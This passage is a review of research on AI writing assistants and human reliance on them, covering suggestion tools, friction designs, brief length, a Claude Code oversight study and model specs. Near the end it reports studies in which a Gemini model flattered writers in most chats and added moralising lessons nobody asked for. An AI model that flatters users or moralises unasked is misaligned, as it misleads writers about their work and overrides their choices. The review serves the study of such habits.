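Lehmann, Markert and colleagues (2022) went further in *Suggestion Lists vs. Continuous Generation* and removed the effort of inserting text. They had 18 people write birthday greetings and holiday stories on their phones in three ways. In one version, the person tapped a phrase from a list of three to add it. In another, the AI added a word every second until the person stopped it. In the third, they typed everything themselves.

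People deleted much of the text that the tool inserted automatically, which suggests that effortless insertion did not make them careless. They pressed backspace an average of 188 times per text with automatic insertion, compared with 40 times when they chose phrases from the list and 46 times without AI. Automatic insertion also took the longest, at 212 seconds compared with 146 without AI, excluding the time the system spent generating text.

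The model was GPT-2, which often wrote things that people didn't want to say, and the texts were only about 60 words long. The mistakes were also easy to spot, because people could tell without looking anything up that the AI had got their own holiday wrong. With a current model and a long script, the generated text would be better and the remaining faults harder to find, so people might well leave more of them in.

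Participants' ratings of ease barely reflected all this deleting. Of the 18 participants, 15 called the automatic version easy or very easy to learn and use, and 17 said the same of the list. So someone choosing a tool may learn more from a small trial than from its ratings. They could ask for a page, then try to change one detail without disturbing the rest.

People felt less like the author of the automatic text, with a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the list and 5 for plain typing. They pressed about twice as many keys as they did with the list, but the extra effort, much of which went into removing words they hadn't chosen, didn't make the text feel more like theirs.

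### More reliance after more preparation

The largest recent difference in reliance comes from an experiment in which asking for suggestions took more work. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, had 46 people read two opposing articles and write an argumentative essay with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The AI drew on both full articles for one group, and only on the passages each person had highlighted while reading for the other. The researchers told both groups how the suggestions worked.

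The study measured reliance as text overlap, the share of words in the final essay that came unchanged from the AI. Overlap averaged 0.71 in the group with ordinary suggestions and 0.92 in the group with personalised ones. The personalised group also made fewer edits, averaging 588 compared with 1,847, and felt less ownership of the essay.

Personalisation didn't make the task easier on any measure the researchers used. People in the personalised group read for about three minutes longer and highlighted 45% of the text, compared with 5% in the other group. Both groups reported similar writing effort and spent about the same time writing. The personalised group did more preparation but still kept more of the AI's text, which we wouldn't expect if simplicity were the main cause of reliance.

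Qin and colleagues think people began highlighting to give the AI input rather than to understand the articles. People may also have seen highlighting as checking done in advance. Because they had picked the evidence themselves, they may have thought a suggestion built from it was less likely to be wrong and needed less review. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that people read the suggestions carelessly, since a writer can read a paragraph closely and decide to keep it.

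Even with ordinary suggestions, 71% of the average essay was unaltered AI text, although individuals varied widely. Participants wrote on set topics for a small payment and could ask the AI for help only by filling in prepared prompts, so people writing something of their own might keep much less of the AI's text.

The result is a reason not to rely on a longer brief to keep people involved. Spending time on the brief may make someone more careful with the draft, or it may make them feel they have already done their part.

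### Less effort and more control

*PromptCanvas* (Amin, Kühle and colleagues, 2025) describes a writing tool that seems to offer some ease of use while letting people decide some things themselves.

PromptCanvas puts the text in the middle of a large workspace and surrounds it with small boxes that each control one feature of it. In the paper's example, a mother wants a new version of "The Three Little Pigs" for her daughter. The tool suggests boxes for things she could change, such as the threat the pigs face, and she adds one for the pigs' names. She asks for names that rhyme, picks a set and clicks a button to rewrite the story with them. In a chat window, she would have to think of each change and describe it in a message, and her earlier requests would scroll out of sight.

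Eighteen people wrote an email and a short story with PromptCanvas and with a chat interface that used the same model. They found PromptCanvas less mentally demanding than chat (an average rating of 1.89 versus 3.06) and less frustrating. PromptCanvas also scored higher on an index of support for creativity, with 82 compared with 62 for chat. In interviews, several said the boxes gave them more control. One felt the story was hers because the boxes handled small pieces of it instead of writing the entire text at once.

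Participants also typed only 4 prompts with PromptCanvas, compared with 11 in chat. The difference overstates the effort saved, because they made some of their requests through boxes instead, creating about 8 for the email and 13 or 14 for the story. But choosing from a few suggested values is probably less work than writing a message, and the boxes stay visible, so people can see what they have asked for.

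PromptCanvas shows that a tool can feel easier and give people more say over the draft, but Amin and colleagues didn't measure how much AI text people kept or whether they checked it. The button that applies the boxes also rewrites the text in the editor, so a careful writer may have to reread all of it after changing three names.

A smaller study, *Do Conversational Interfaces Limit Creativity?* (Sood, Llano and McCormack, 2025), found the more familiar trade-off. Eight people planned characters or fictional worlds using both a chat window and a tool where they linked boxes into a diagram, with each box passing its text to the next. This study comes closer to testing the idea about simplicity than the Doki study does, because the same people used an easier interface and a harder one with the same language model.

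Participants rated the chat window easier to use than the diagram, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 2.9. One said that chat was "taking over the process, making me more reliant", and another found that she engaged less with it and asked more general questions. These comments are consistent with Liu and colleagues' interpretation, but the remark about reliance came from one person in a study of eight, and the differences in ratings weren't statistically significant. Another participant completed the task easily in chat but couldn't use the diagram tool at all, so a harder tool would have prevented her from over-relying on AI only by stopping her from using AI.

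### How approval changes with experience

The Doki study followed people for only a week. Much larger records exist of how people supervise agents over time, but they come from coding, which is different enough from creative work that they are only an analogy.

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before each action, such as running a command, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Anthropic took the gradual rise as a sign that trust builds steadily, but noted that some users may have changed the default to suit their preferences as they got to know the product.

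This resembles the four Doki users who moved towards the agents. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reported that experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So they hadn't all stopped paying attention. Many seem to have stopped approving every step and instead watched the agent, interrupting when something looked wrong. Part of the increase is probably because someone who approves each action can refuse it, and so has less need to interrupt.

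People who approve every step may not check much anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests, though this is partly to be expected because most of the requests were probably harmless. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. Anthropic published the figures to argue for replacing the requests with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

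Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Plans come up less often and contain choices that the user may have opinions about. Reading one plan also takes less effort than inspecting fifty actions, and correcting it takes less effort than undoing the work that follows from it.

In creative work, the closest equivalent to a plan is an outline or storyboard, and the closest to a permission prompt is a request to approve each shot. People may well get just as tired of approving shots. But a shot can be wrong simply because this filmmaker wanted something else, whereas a dangerous command is dangerous whoever runs it. She might be more interested in her fiftieth shot than a programmer is in a fiftieth command, especially if the film is about her own family.

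## Deciding whether to write before asking the AI

The filmmaker with the swimming pool documentary can write her own narration, however rough, and then ask the AI for help with it, or she can start by asking the AI for a draft and work from that.

Many people write first, at least when the task is an essay. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) collected 129 proposal drafts from students, who said they had used no AI for 54% of them. For most of the others, students said they had used AI to improve their writing, and they reported asking it to generate part or all of the essay for only eight drafts. Students have reasons to play down their AI use, so actual use may be higher. One student in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, wrote a skeleton by hand and explained, "I don't want AI to spit an outline out for me."

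### Something to compare the draft with

The main argument for writing first is that it helps people judge the AI's draft. Suppose the filmmaker has written that the pool matters because it is the only place in town where teenagers and pensioners meet. If the AI then sends her a fluent narration about the building's history and the threat of closure, she will notice that her point is missing. If she had asked for the draft first, the closure might have seemed the obvious subject, and checking for mistakes wouldn't have helped because the draft contains none.

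Psychologists call the pull of a first answer "anchoring." *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026), a study of people learning to write audio descriptions for videos, warns that editors may make small changes to flawed text when they should rewrite it.

There are also good arguments for starting with a generated draft. Beginners can often react to a text before they can write one, and some people find out what they want by seeing a draft they dislike. A generated draft is also easy to throw away, as the documentary maker did with her two openings.

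People who write before asking the AI may still discard their own text. In *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of students writing essays with ChatGPT, one student wrote three paragraphs alone, asked ChatGPT to elaborate, and then replaced the draft with ChatGPT's version. Another student asked for a complete essay at the start but used it only as a reference and wrote something different.

### Making people think before they see the answer

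Some tools set the order of writing and asking by adding friction, meaning deliberate effort or delay before a person sees the AI's output. Much of the work on friction goes back to *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which borrowed the idea of "cognitive forcing" from medicine. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt a quick judgement and make themselves reason about the case.

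In their experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. In the ordinary versions, the advice appeared immediately with an explanation. In the three forcing versions, people made their own choice before seeing the advice, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

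When the AI picked out the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% of the time in the forcing versions. The forcing versions helped, but people who had no AI did much better on the same questions. They found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing versions. People also found the forcing versions more complex than the ordinary ones.

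Making a choice first worked no better than waiting 30 seconds. People may have used the wait to think of an answer, as Buçinca and colleagues expected, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. The experiment therefore leaves open whether people need to commit to their own answer or just need a pause.

### How Engage-to-Unlock works

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) studied that question in a writing experiment run mainly from Google DeepMind. Their tool, Engage-to-Unlock, doesn't generate text for people until they have contributed something themselves.

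The 398 participants, nearly all of them graduates, wrote at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources, two favourable and two critical. The AI had two modes, both using the same Gemini model. "Tell-me" was an ordinary chatbot that would write text on request. "Teach-me" was a coach instructed not to suggest arguments, judge the writer's ideas or produce any wording for the essay. When one participant asked the coach for the best strategy for a working week, it declined to choose one and asked what approaches they had noticed in the sources.

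One group wrote without AI, and a second had Tell-me from the start. The Engage-to-Unlock group started with Teach-me and could switch to Tell-me once a progress indicator was full. A language model read their drafts as they wrote. A clear position filled half of the indicator and a claim supporting it filled the other half, with partial credit for incomplete versions. A sentence such as "A four-day week is a good idea because rested staff make fewer mistakes" might be enough to unlock Tell-me.

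The last group, called time-matched, also began with Teach-me, but the researchers paired each person with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group. Tell-me was set to open after as many minutes as it had taken to open for their partner, whatever the person had written by then.

| | No AI | Standard chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Time-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 107 | 94 |
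| Prompts per person | – | 3.35 | 7.70 | 5.40 |
| Share of the essay copied from the AI | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Essays with any copied AI text | – | 71% | 47% | 38% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent on the later checking task | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

### What reduced the copying

People in the Engage-to-Unlock group copied much less than those with the standard chatbot. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the tool as a whole very probably caused the difference.

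It is less clear that having a position reduced copying, because the time-matched group copied just as little. Of the 60 people in that group who received Tell-me, 38 had not written a position and a supporting claim when it opened, including 16 who had written nothing. If people need a view of their own to avoid copying the AI's text, this group should have copied more.

The time-matched result is less reliable than it looks, though. Tell-me never opened for 34 of the group's 94 members. Twelve finished before it was due, eight had partners who never unlocked it, and a software fault stopped the timer for the other 14. These 34 had a coach that wouldn't write for them, so they had almost nothing to copy. If they copied nothing, the other 60 must have averaged about 38% (24.5 × 94 ÷ 60). The same calculation for the Engage-to-Unlock group, where nine people never unlocked Tell-me, gives about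 30%.

The rule may have worked better than the delay, but individuals varied so much that the eight-point gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also recruited the time-matched group later, so its members may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured.

A bigger problem is that both restricted groups had the coach. Nobody in the study wrote alone for a while and then received an ordinary chatbot, which is what most people would mean by writing first. Because the delay always came with coaching, either could have reduced the copying.

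The coach also accounts for most of the extra prompts. About 81% of the Engage-to-Unlock group's prompts went to Teach-me, leaving about 1.5 per person for the mode that could write. The time-matched group sent that mode about 1.3 each, while people with the standard chatbot averaged 3.35 prompts. Su and colleagues suggest that the higher total may reflect greater engagement with the coach's guidance. Some of the extra prompts may also have been attempts to get an answer from a chatbot that wouldn't give one.

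Of the 98 people who unlocked Tell-me by contributing, only 46 went on to send it a prompt. Among the essays that contained any AI text, the copied share was about 59% with Engage-to-Unlock and 66% with the standard chatbot. Most of the drop in copying therefore came from people who used no AI text at all, and those who did use it were only a little more selective.

One participant's session suggests how this can happen. The participant discussed the sources with the coach and had already written about 200 words when they unlocked Tell-me after 29 minutes, so there was little left for the AI to write. They switched to Tell-me 18 minutes later, asked it nothing and submitted 218 words.

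Limiting the AI without delaying it may have a similar effect. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, gave some students unlimited AI help with a short essay and others at most three prompts, with answers of up to 100 words. Five of the eight students with limited access would have submitted the essay as independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access. The essays written with unlimited access also looked more like the AI's writing. This is weak evidence because the study had only 24 students, including a group without AI.

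### Effort, control and checking

Engage-to-Unlock made people work harder. They rated their effort at 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for the standard chatbot, and spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay. They didn't report clearly more frustration or disruption, but they also didn't feel clearly more in control, more satisfied or more willing to publish the essay under their own name. This is a little surprising given how much more of it they had written.

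After the essay, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half of the passages contained a planted error, either a misreported finding or a conclusion that didn't follow. All four groups judged between 62% and 66% of the passages correctly, with no clear differences. The Engage-to-Unlock group should have been more accurate if forming a position gives people a better standard for judging AI text.

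The Engage-to-Unlock group finished checking the passages almost five minutes sooner than the standard chatbot group, so the two groups spent about the same time overall. Su and colleagues suggest that people who think early have less thinking to do later. But the people who wrote without any AI did all their own thinking, and they took 21 minutes, nearly as long as the chatbot users. The coach doesn't explain the speed very well either, because the time-matched group also had it and took 20 minutes.

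When people spotted an error, the Engage-to-Unlock group identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard chatbot group. But across all the flawed passages, the Engage-to-Unlock group spotted and correctly classified 44%, compared with 38% for the standard chatbot group, a difference that could be due to chance.

The passages were also not drafts of the participants' own essays, so the experiment doesn't test the filmmaker's situation, where a draft can be accurate and still miss her point. The researchers counted the claims and counterclaims in the essays but didn't have anyone rate their quality. The essays were about equally varied across the groups.

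### Listing ideas first

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test of order, without a coach. They asked 60 people to list arguments for a health claim, such as that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

The researchers concluded that using the AI from the beginning made people's ideas less original, by which they meant more similar to the AI's. The average similarity score was 0.90 for people who used the AI from the beginning and 0.65 for people who thought first. This difference is partly built into the design, because people who think first can't copy the AI's ideas until they start using it. The score also combines an idea's resemblance to every suggestion the AI made, so it tends to rise when someone asks for more suggestions. Nobody judged whether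 the ideas were new or good.

People who thought first listed more ideas (5.6 compared with 3.9), but this difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and each person's ideas were no more varied.

The effect on how people felt was clearer. Those who thought first rated their ownership of the ideas at 5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for those who started with the AI. They also felt more in control and more confident in their creativity. Some of the gap in confidence existed before the task. But during the task, confidence also fell from 5.1 to 4.6 among people who started with the AI, while it hardly changed among the others.

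A participant who had started with the AI said it did all the writing and "I just read it to make sure that it makes sense." That check is reasonable, and it may be the only one people can make if they haven't yet decided what they think.

### How much time there is

Thinking first takes time, and Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) show how much this matters in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water contamination case. They read seven documents, some more trustworthy than others, and wrote an essay justifying their decision.

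Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot, which had access to the documents, for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it, or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents, and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for faults such as invented facts. The scores therefore measure how well people used the material, not how well they wrote.

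| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| AI throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| AI in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No AI | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes in total, those who had the AI from the start did clearly better than those who got it at the end. The late group worked alone for nearly seven minutes and then had just over three minutes with the chatbot, and 38% of them used it little or not at all.

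With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. The experiment is good evidence that the best order depends on the time available, but only suggestive evidence that early access to the AI makes the essay worse when writers have plenty of time.

The evidence for an effect on memory was stronger. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had the AI throughout could correctly summarise about two of the seven documents afterwards, compared with three for those without AI. A documentary maker who will have to answer questions about her film might care more about this difference than about the essay score.

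Despite having 20 minutes afterwards to think for themselves, people who had the AI only for the first 10 of their 30 minutes scored only slightly higher than people who had 10 minutes in total. They also came up with hardly any more arguments that the AI hadn't mentioned. Zhi and colleagues think the early answers narrowed what people went on to consider, even though many had used the chatbot only to summarise documents or clarify details.

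People who write alone also risk settling on one side. Among participants given 30 minutes, those who got the AI late scored almost exactly the same as those who never had it, but their essays were more balanced. The average gap between the numbers of arguments for and against was 3.4, compared with 4.4 without AI. One participant, who had already written an essay, asked the chatbot about the pros and cons of the offer and then added a benefit it had brought up that the essay had left out, the immediate financial relief for the city.

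### Planning a story and letting the AI write it

All of these experiments used argumentative essays, which are usually better when they cover more of the evidence. Fiction isn't judged by that standard, and a fiction writer may be happy to ignore the other side.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested at which stage people should contribute to a short story. Each story passed through a chain in which one contributor planned it, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. The researchers compared all-human and all-AI chains with chains where people did only one kind of job. Independent readers rated creativity out of 7. The researchers also measured semantic dispersion, which is higher when stories written from the same prompt differ more in meaning.

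| | Semantic dispersion of the final stories |
|---|---|
| All AI | 0.19 |
| AI plan, human draft, AI revisions | 0.28 |
| Human plan, AI draft and revisions | 0.36 |
| AI plan and draft, human revisions | 0.40 |
| All human | 0.53 |

Stories with a human plan were much more varied than stories made entirely by AI, and readers didn't rate them as clearly less creative. Drafts people wrote from AI plans were about as varied as drafts the AI wrote from human plans, but they lost more of that variety when the AI revised them. When the AI revised its own stories, it mostly rephrased and elaborated on what was there, so revision may replace a person's sentences but keep the events set by their plan.

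This somewhat supports starting with one's own attempt, even when the AI will do all the writing. The attempt can be short, since the plans only had to be 60 words long.

The results for people who revised AI drafts complicate the case against starting from one. Anchoring evidently didn't stop them from cutting and changing much of what they received, and as a result their stories were the most varied of any group that used AI. Their stories averaged 4.5 for creativity, compared with 5.1 for the all-AI stories, although that difference wasn't statistically clear. These writers had been told to make the story as creative as possible and couldn't paste text, so someone revising a draft at home might change much less.

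The experiment used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model, so readers might rate a current model's stories differently. Each contributor also worked on only one stage, so nobody compared an AI draft with a plan they had written themselves.

For images, a user's own first attempt could be a sketch, but many people who use image generators can't draw. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) points out that chatbots often return a finished picture before the user has considered any alternatives. People made more novel and diverse images when they used a tool that separated exploring directions from refining one of them than when they used ChatGPT. Both tools gave them AI help from the start, so looking at several rough directions first may offer some of the benefit of sketching.

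### When to start with the AI and when to start alone

Starting with the AI makes most sense when time is short and the job is to understand existing material. If the filmmaker has an hour to understand a long council report on the pool, she should probably ask for a summary. It also makes sense when she has no view yet and is willing to throw the drafts away, or when she is filling in a funding form that nobody will read for its voice.

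If she does start with the AI's plan, she can still question it before accepting a draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although people thought it was more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. The filmmaker might notice that the plan depends on viewers already caring whether the pool closes.

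She has good reason to start the narration alone if she has time, because the film is supposed to express her view of the place. A short plan, or a few sentences on what the pool means to the town and why, would be enough to compare with the AI's version. She can then ask the AI what she has missed before asking it for any wording, and keep her own version in a separate file so that she doesn't overwrite it with the AI's text without noticing.

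## Writing the brief and what the assistant should ask in return

However much the filmmaker has worked out by herself, the AI can use only what she tells it. Suppose she sends a brief of 15 words:

> Write a three-minute narration for a film about our town's swimming pool, which might close.

Narrators speak about 130 to 150 words a minute, according to Automattic Design's *Design Writing* (2026), a post from the company behind WordPress.com, so a three-minute film with continuous narration needs 390 to 450 words. To write that much from a one-sentence brief, the AI has to make most of the decisions that give the film its character.

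Now suppose she spends a few more minutes on the brief and sends 100 words:

> Write a three-minute narration for a film about our town's swimming pool, which might close. Follow Maureen, 71, who swims at seven every morning and has taught half the town's teenagers to dive. The pool matters because it is the only place where pensioners and teenagers meet. Don't mention the building's history. Keep it dry and a bit funny, as if a neighbour were talking, and never ask viewers to feel sad. Nobody knows yet what the council will decide, so don't guess. End with Maureen telling a boy to straighten his legs. Use short, plain sentences.

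| | After 15 words | After 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Main character | The AI picks one, or does without | Maureen |
| Why the pool matters | The AI decides, and may well choose the closure | Pensioners and teenagers meet there |
| Tone | The AI decides, and may well choose a sad one | Dry and a bit funny |
| Ending | The AI decides, perhaps on an appeal to the council | Maureen correcting a dive |

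The longer brief still leaves the opening, the order of events and almost everything about Maureen to the AI. It might invent details about her, such as a late husband who loved the pool, which would be harmless in a short story but not in this documentary.

Some additions to a brief also affect the draft more than others. Automattic's writers think that examples teach an AI a voice while adjectives barely affect it, and that instructions about tone have around 5% of the effect people assume. That figure is an impression from practice, not a measurement. If it is roughly right, "dry and a bit funny" is the weakest part of the brief, and she would do better to paste in a paragraph of narration she has written herself.

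### Making short briefs cost more

Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried to get people to write longer briefs without forbidding short ones. In an earlier experiment, they had set strict limits on prompt length, from 3 to 150 words, and people who wrote longer prompts felt more psychological ownership of the resulting story, meaning it felt more like their own. But few people would put up with a strict minimum in a tool they use every day.

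The new design puts a gauge under the prompt box. Each word fills part of it, and 150 words fill it completely. Someone who wants to send a shorter prompt has to fill the rest by hand. In one version they hold down the send button for up to 60 seconds. In the other they move a small slider up and down, up to 225 times. For a prompt of *w* words, the number of slider movements is

225 × (1 − w/150)

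Joshi and Vogel set the maximum at 225 movements because five colleagues took a median of 267 milliseconds per movement, so all 225 take about a minute, as long as the longest button press. A 15-word prompt fills 10% of the gauge, which leaves 90% of the movements, or 203 after rounding. In the other version, the user holds the button for 54 seconds after the same prompt. At 125 words, 38 movements remain.

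Each missing word therefore adds 1.5 movements or 0.4 seconds of holding. Someone who types 40 words a minute takes 1.5 seconds to type one, even without stopping to think. So the quickest way to finish was still to write a short prompt and wait. If the gauge made people write more, it was probably because waiting is dull or because it gave them time to think of something to add. Seven participants mentioned having time to reflect or being encouraged to add detail.

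In the first experiment, 29 people each wrote three prompts for short stories about three given nouns. They used an ordinary send button first, then the two gauges in random order. The second experiment repeated this with 30 new people and added AI suggestions, which appeared whenever someone stopped typing for a second. Each suggestion was a question about the story, such as how the relationship between the characters influenced it. People could ignore the question or write a response.

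| Median | Ordinary button | Long press | Slider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without suggestions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 15 | 35 | 49 |
| Ownership, out of 100 | 28.3 | 41 | 47.5 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Frustration, out of 100 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| **With suggestions** | | | |
| Words in the prompt | 19 | 155 | 150.5 |
| Ownership, out of 100 | 39.5 | 59.1 | 49.4 |
| Effort, out of 100 | 9.5 | 50 | 45 |

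Both gauges led to longer prompts and more ownership, but also to more effort and frustration. The stories also resembled the prompts more closely. However, with both gauges, 16 of the 29 people in the first experiment sent their prompt at the same length as when they first tried to send it. Most of them waited or moved the slider instead of adding to the prompt.

Joshi and Vogel always had people use the ordinary button first, because people who had just used a gauge might have kept writing more with the ordinary button. But this order means that practice, or warming to the task, could explain some of the increase. The median prompt was already 31 words long when people first touched the slider, about twice the length with the ordinary button. People may have read the instructions and wanted to avoid the slider, or they may have been getting into the exercise.

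### What the extra effort did

The data only loosely support the idea that people felt more ownership because they had decided more of the story. Ownership correlated weakly with the length of the prompt (0.28) and more strongly with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.50). One participant felt a slightly deeper connection to the story because moving the slider "felt like work."

If shaking a slider can make a story feel more like one's own, that feeling is a poor measure of how much a person contributed. Effort doesn't always strengthen the feeling, though, and it didn't for the people who deleted AI text in Lehmann and colleagues' phone experiment.

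The suggestions made prompts much longer with either gauge, but ownership did not clearly rise compared with the first experiment. Joshi and Vogel think ownership may level off as prompts get longer, or the suggestions may have influenced what people thought about, making the extra detail feel less like theirs. The experiments may also have been too small to detect an increase. With the long press, median ownership was 18 points higher in the group that got suggestions, but comparing two groups of about 30 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

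The median prompts with suggestions were also almost exactly as long as the gauge required, so many people were probably writing until it was full. That can add useful detail or padding, and nobody rated the stories. Participants could not revise the stories either, so the experiments don't show whether a longer brief makes people check a draft more carefully. Qin and colleagues' highlighting experiment gives some reason to doubt that it does.

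The result for the ordinary button matters most for chat assistants, which have no gauge. With that button, the suggestions raised the median prompt from 15 words to only 19, a difference that could be due to chance, although people found the task more demanding than the first group had. Many people evidently sent the prompt without answering when they could.

Joshi and Vogel suggest that people might choose to turn on such a gauge, as some people lock themselves out of their phones. That seems more realistic than a company adding one for everybody. The filmmaker might accept it for her narration, but not for an email asking the council when the pool opens.

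### Drafting, asking or stating assumptions

If the filmmaker sends her 15-word brief anyway, the assistant can write the narration at once, ask her questions first, or write it and tell her what it has assumed.

An assistant that starts writing immediately respects the user's request. She gets a draft in seconds, and if it's mournful, it may show her that she wants a funny film. Unwanted questions slow her down. They can also be paternalistic, because an assistant that withholds a draft until an adult has thought harder about her own film is deciding how she should work. She may have left out the tone because she doesn't mind what it is.

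On the other hand, the AI can't guess that Maureen exists. If it had an even chance of making each choice (character, tone and ending) as she would, and the choices were independent, it would get all three right one time in eight. Asking questions first also lets her answer before a draft can sway her idea of the film.

Whether the questions are worth her time depends on how much time or money a wrong guess would waste. Suppose she needs two minutes to answer three questions, and six minutes to read an unsuitable draft and write a better brief. Then asking saves time on average only if the chance of an unsuitable draft is more than one in three. Asking soon becomes worthwhile for video, because clips are expensive to generate. At $3.20 a clip, the price Doki's users could pay, a film with 40 shots costs $128 to generate, so an agent should ask about the tone before it makes the clips.

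Questions steer people too. If the assistant asks whether the film should be hopeful or angry, the filmmaker may not consider making it funny. "What is this film for?" is harder to answer but doesn't limit her to two options.

The third approach is to write the draft and add a short note listing its assumptions, for example that the narration follows a retired lifeguard, takes a sad tone and ends with an appeal to the council. She can read the note in a few seconds and correct any of it. But she may skip it because it comes with a finished draft. It may also leave out the most important assumption, such as that the film should be about the closure at all. Ghosh and colleagues reduced over-reliance on AI plans by getting people to find the hidden assumptions themselves, which is more active than reading a list.

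For text, a draft with two or three stated assumptions seems the best default, because a wrong draft is easy to discard. The assistant should ask questions first when the piece depends on facts only the person has, as a wedding speech does, or when the next step takes a lot of time, effort or money. If the request is for a birthday card rhyme, the assistant should just write it. These recommendations are a judgement about the time, effort and money at stake, since neither Joshi and Vogel nor Bui and colleagues, who tested questions during personal writing, compared the three approaches.

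Automattic's design team created instructions for AI agents that write the text on buttons, headings and error messages. Before writing, the agent asks about the audience, the voice and any constraints. If the designer already has a guide to the brand's language, the agent condenses it into a short file instead. Asking first makes sense for a company that needs hundreds of pieces of text in the same voice, because one set of answers can serve for all of them, whereas the filmmaker would have to answer again for her next film.

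### What the developers' rules say

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how it wants its models to behave. One guideline in the February 2025 version, as listed by the commentator Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, was to "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." That covers two of the filmmaker's three options and leaves the choice between them to the model. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) was more specific about agents that act on a person's behalf, saying they should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask where appropriate. OpenAI's example was a user who asks an agent to clean up their desktop and loses all their files.

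In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, one of which is human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

That principle doesn't settle what to do with a thin brief. An assistant could support the filmmaker's agency by asking what she thinks about the pool, or by accepting that she has chosen to leave the details to it. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the new version of the spec as a whole. He found it close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and thought many of its new examples had answers too obvious to help a model with hard cases.

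Two other changes affect writing more directly. OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style and wants style to follow the user's preferences more closely, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. It also added guidance on using memories and earlier conversations to infer what a person intends. An assistant with a good memory could fill some of the gaps in a short brief without asking. But if the filmmaker's last three films were melancholy, it might assume that this one should be too, and she would have even less reason to notice that it had made a choice.

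Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. It treats relying on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. One person who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, while another does. This is close to judging over-reliance by a person's own standards, and it has the same difficulty, which is that Claude usually sees only one request. The 15-word brief doesn't show whether the filmmaker wants to become a better writer or just needs a narration by Friday. Claude could often find out by asking one question.

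Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude.

HumanAgencyBench, which outside researchers Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues published in 2025, measures how often assistants show six behaviours that support a user's agency, including asking clarifying questions. The assistants' support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied a lot between developers. The models tested are now old, and a high score for asking questions wouldn't show that users welcomed them.

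### Habits that get in a writer's way

An assistant's replies can also make a weak brief worse. Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, examined 24 chats with one of Google's Gemini 3 models for five habits that can do this. Each chat was about writing a folktale, poem, children's book or novel, on a subject such as a serial killer or making breakfast. In every chat the researchers typed five lines designed to provoke the habits, then judged whether each habit appeared.

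| Habit | Chats, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy: excessive praise or agreement | 22 |
| Anchoring: sticking to the earlier framing | 10 |
| Looping: repeating similar suggestions | 8 |
| Moralising: adding a lesson nobody asked for | 6 |
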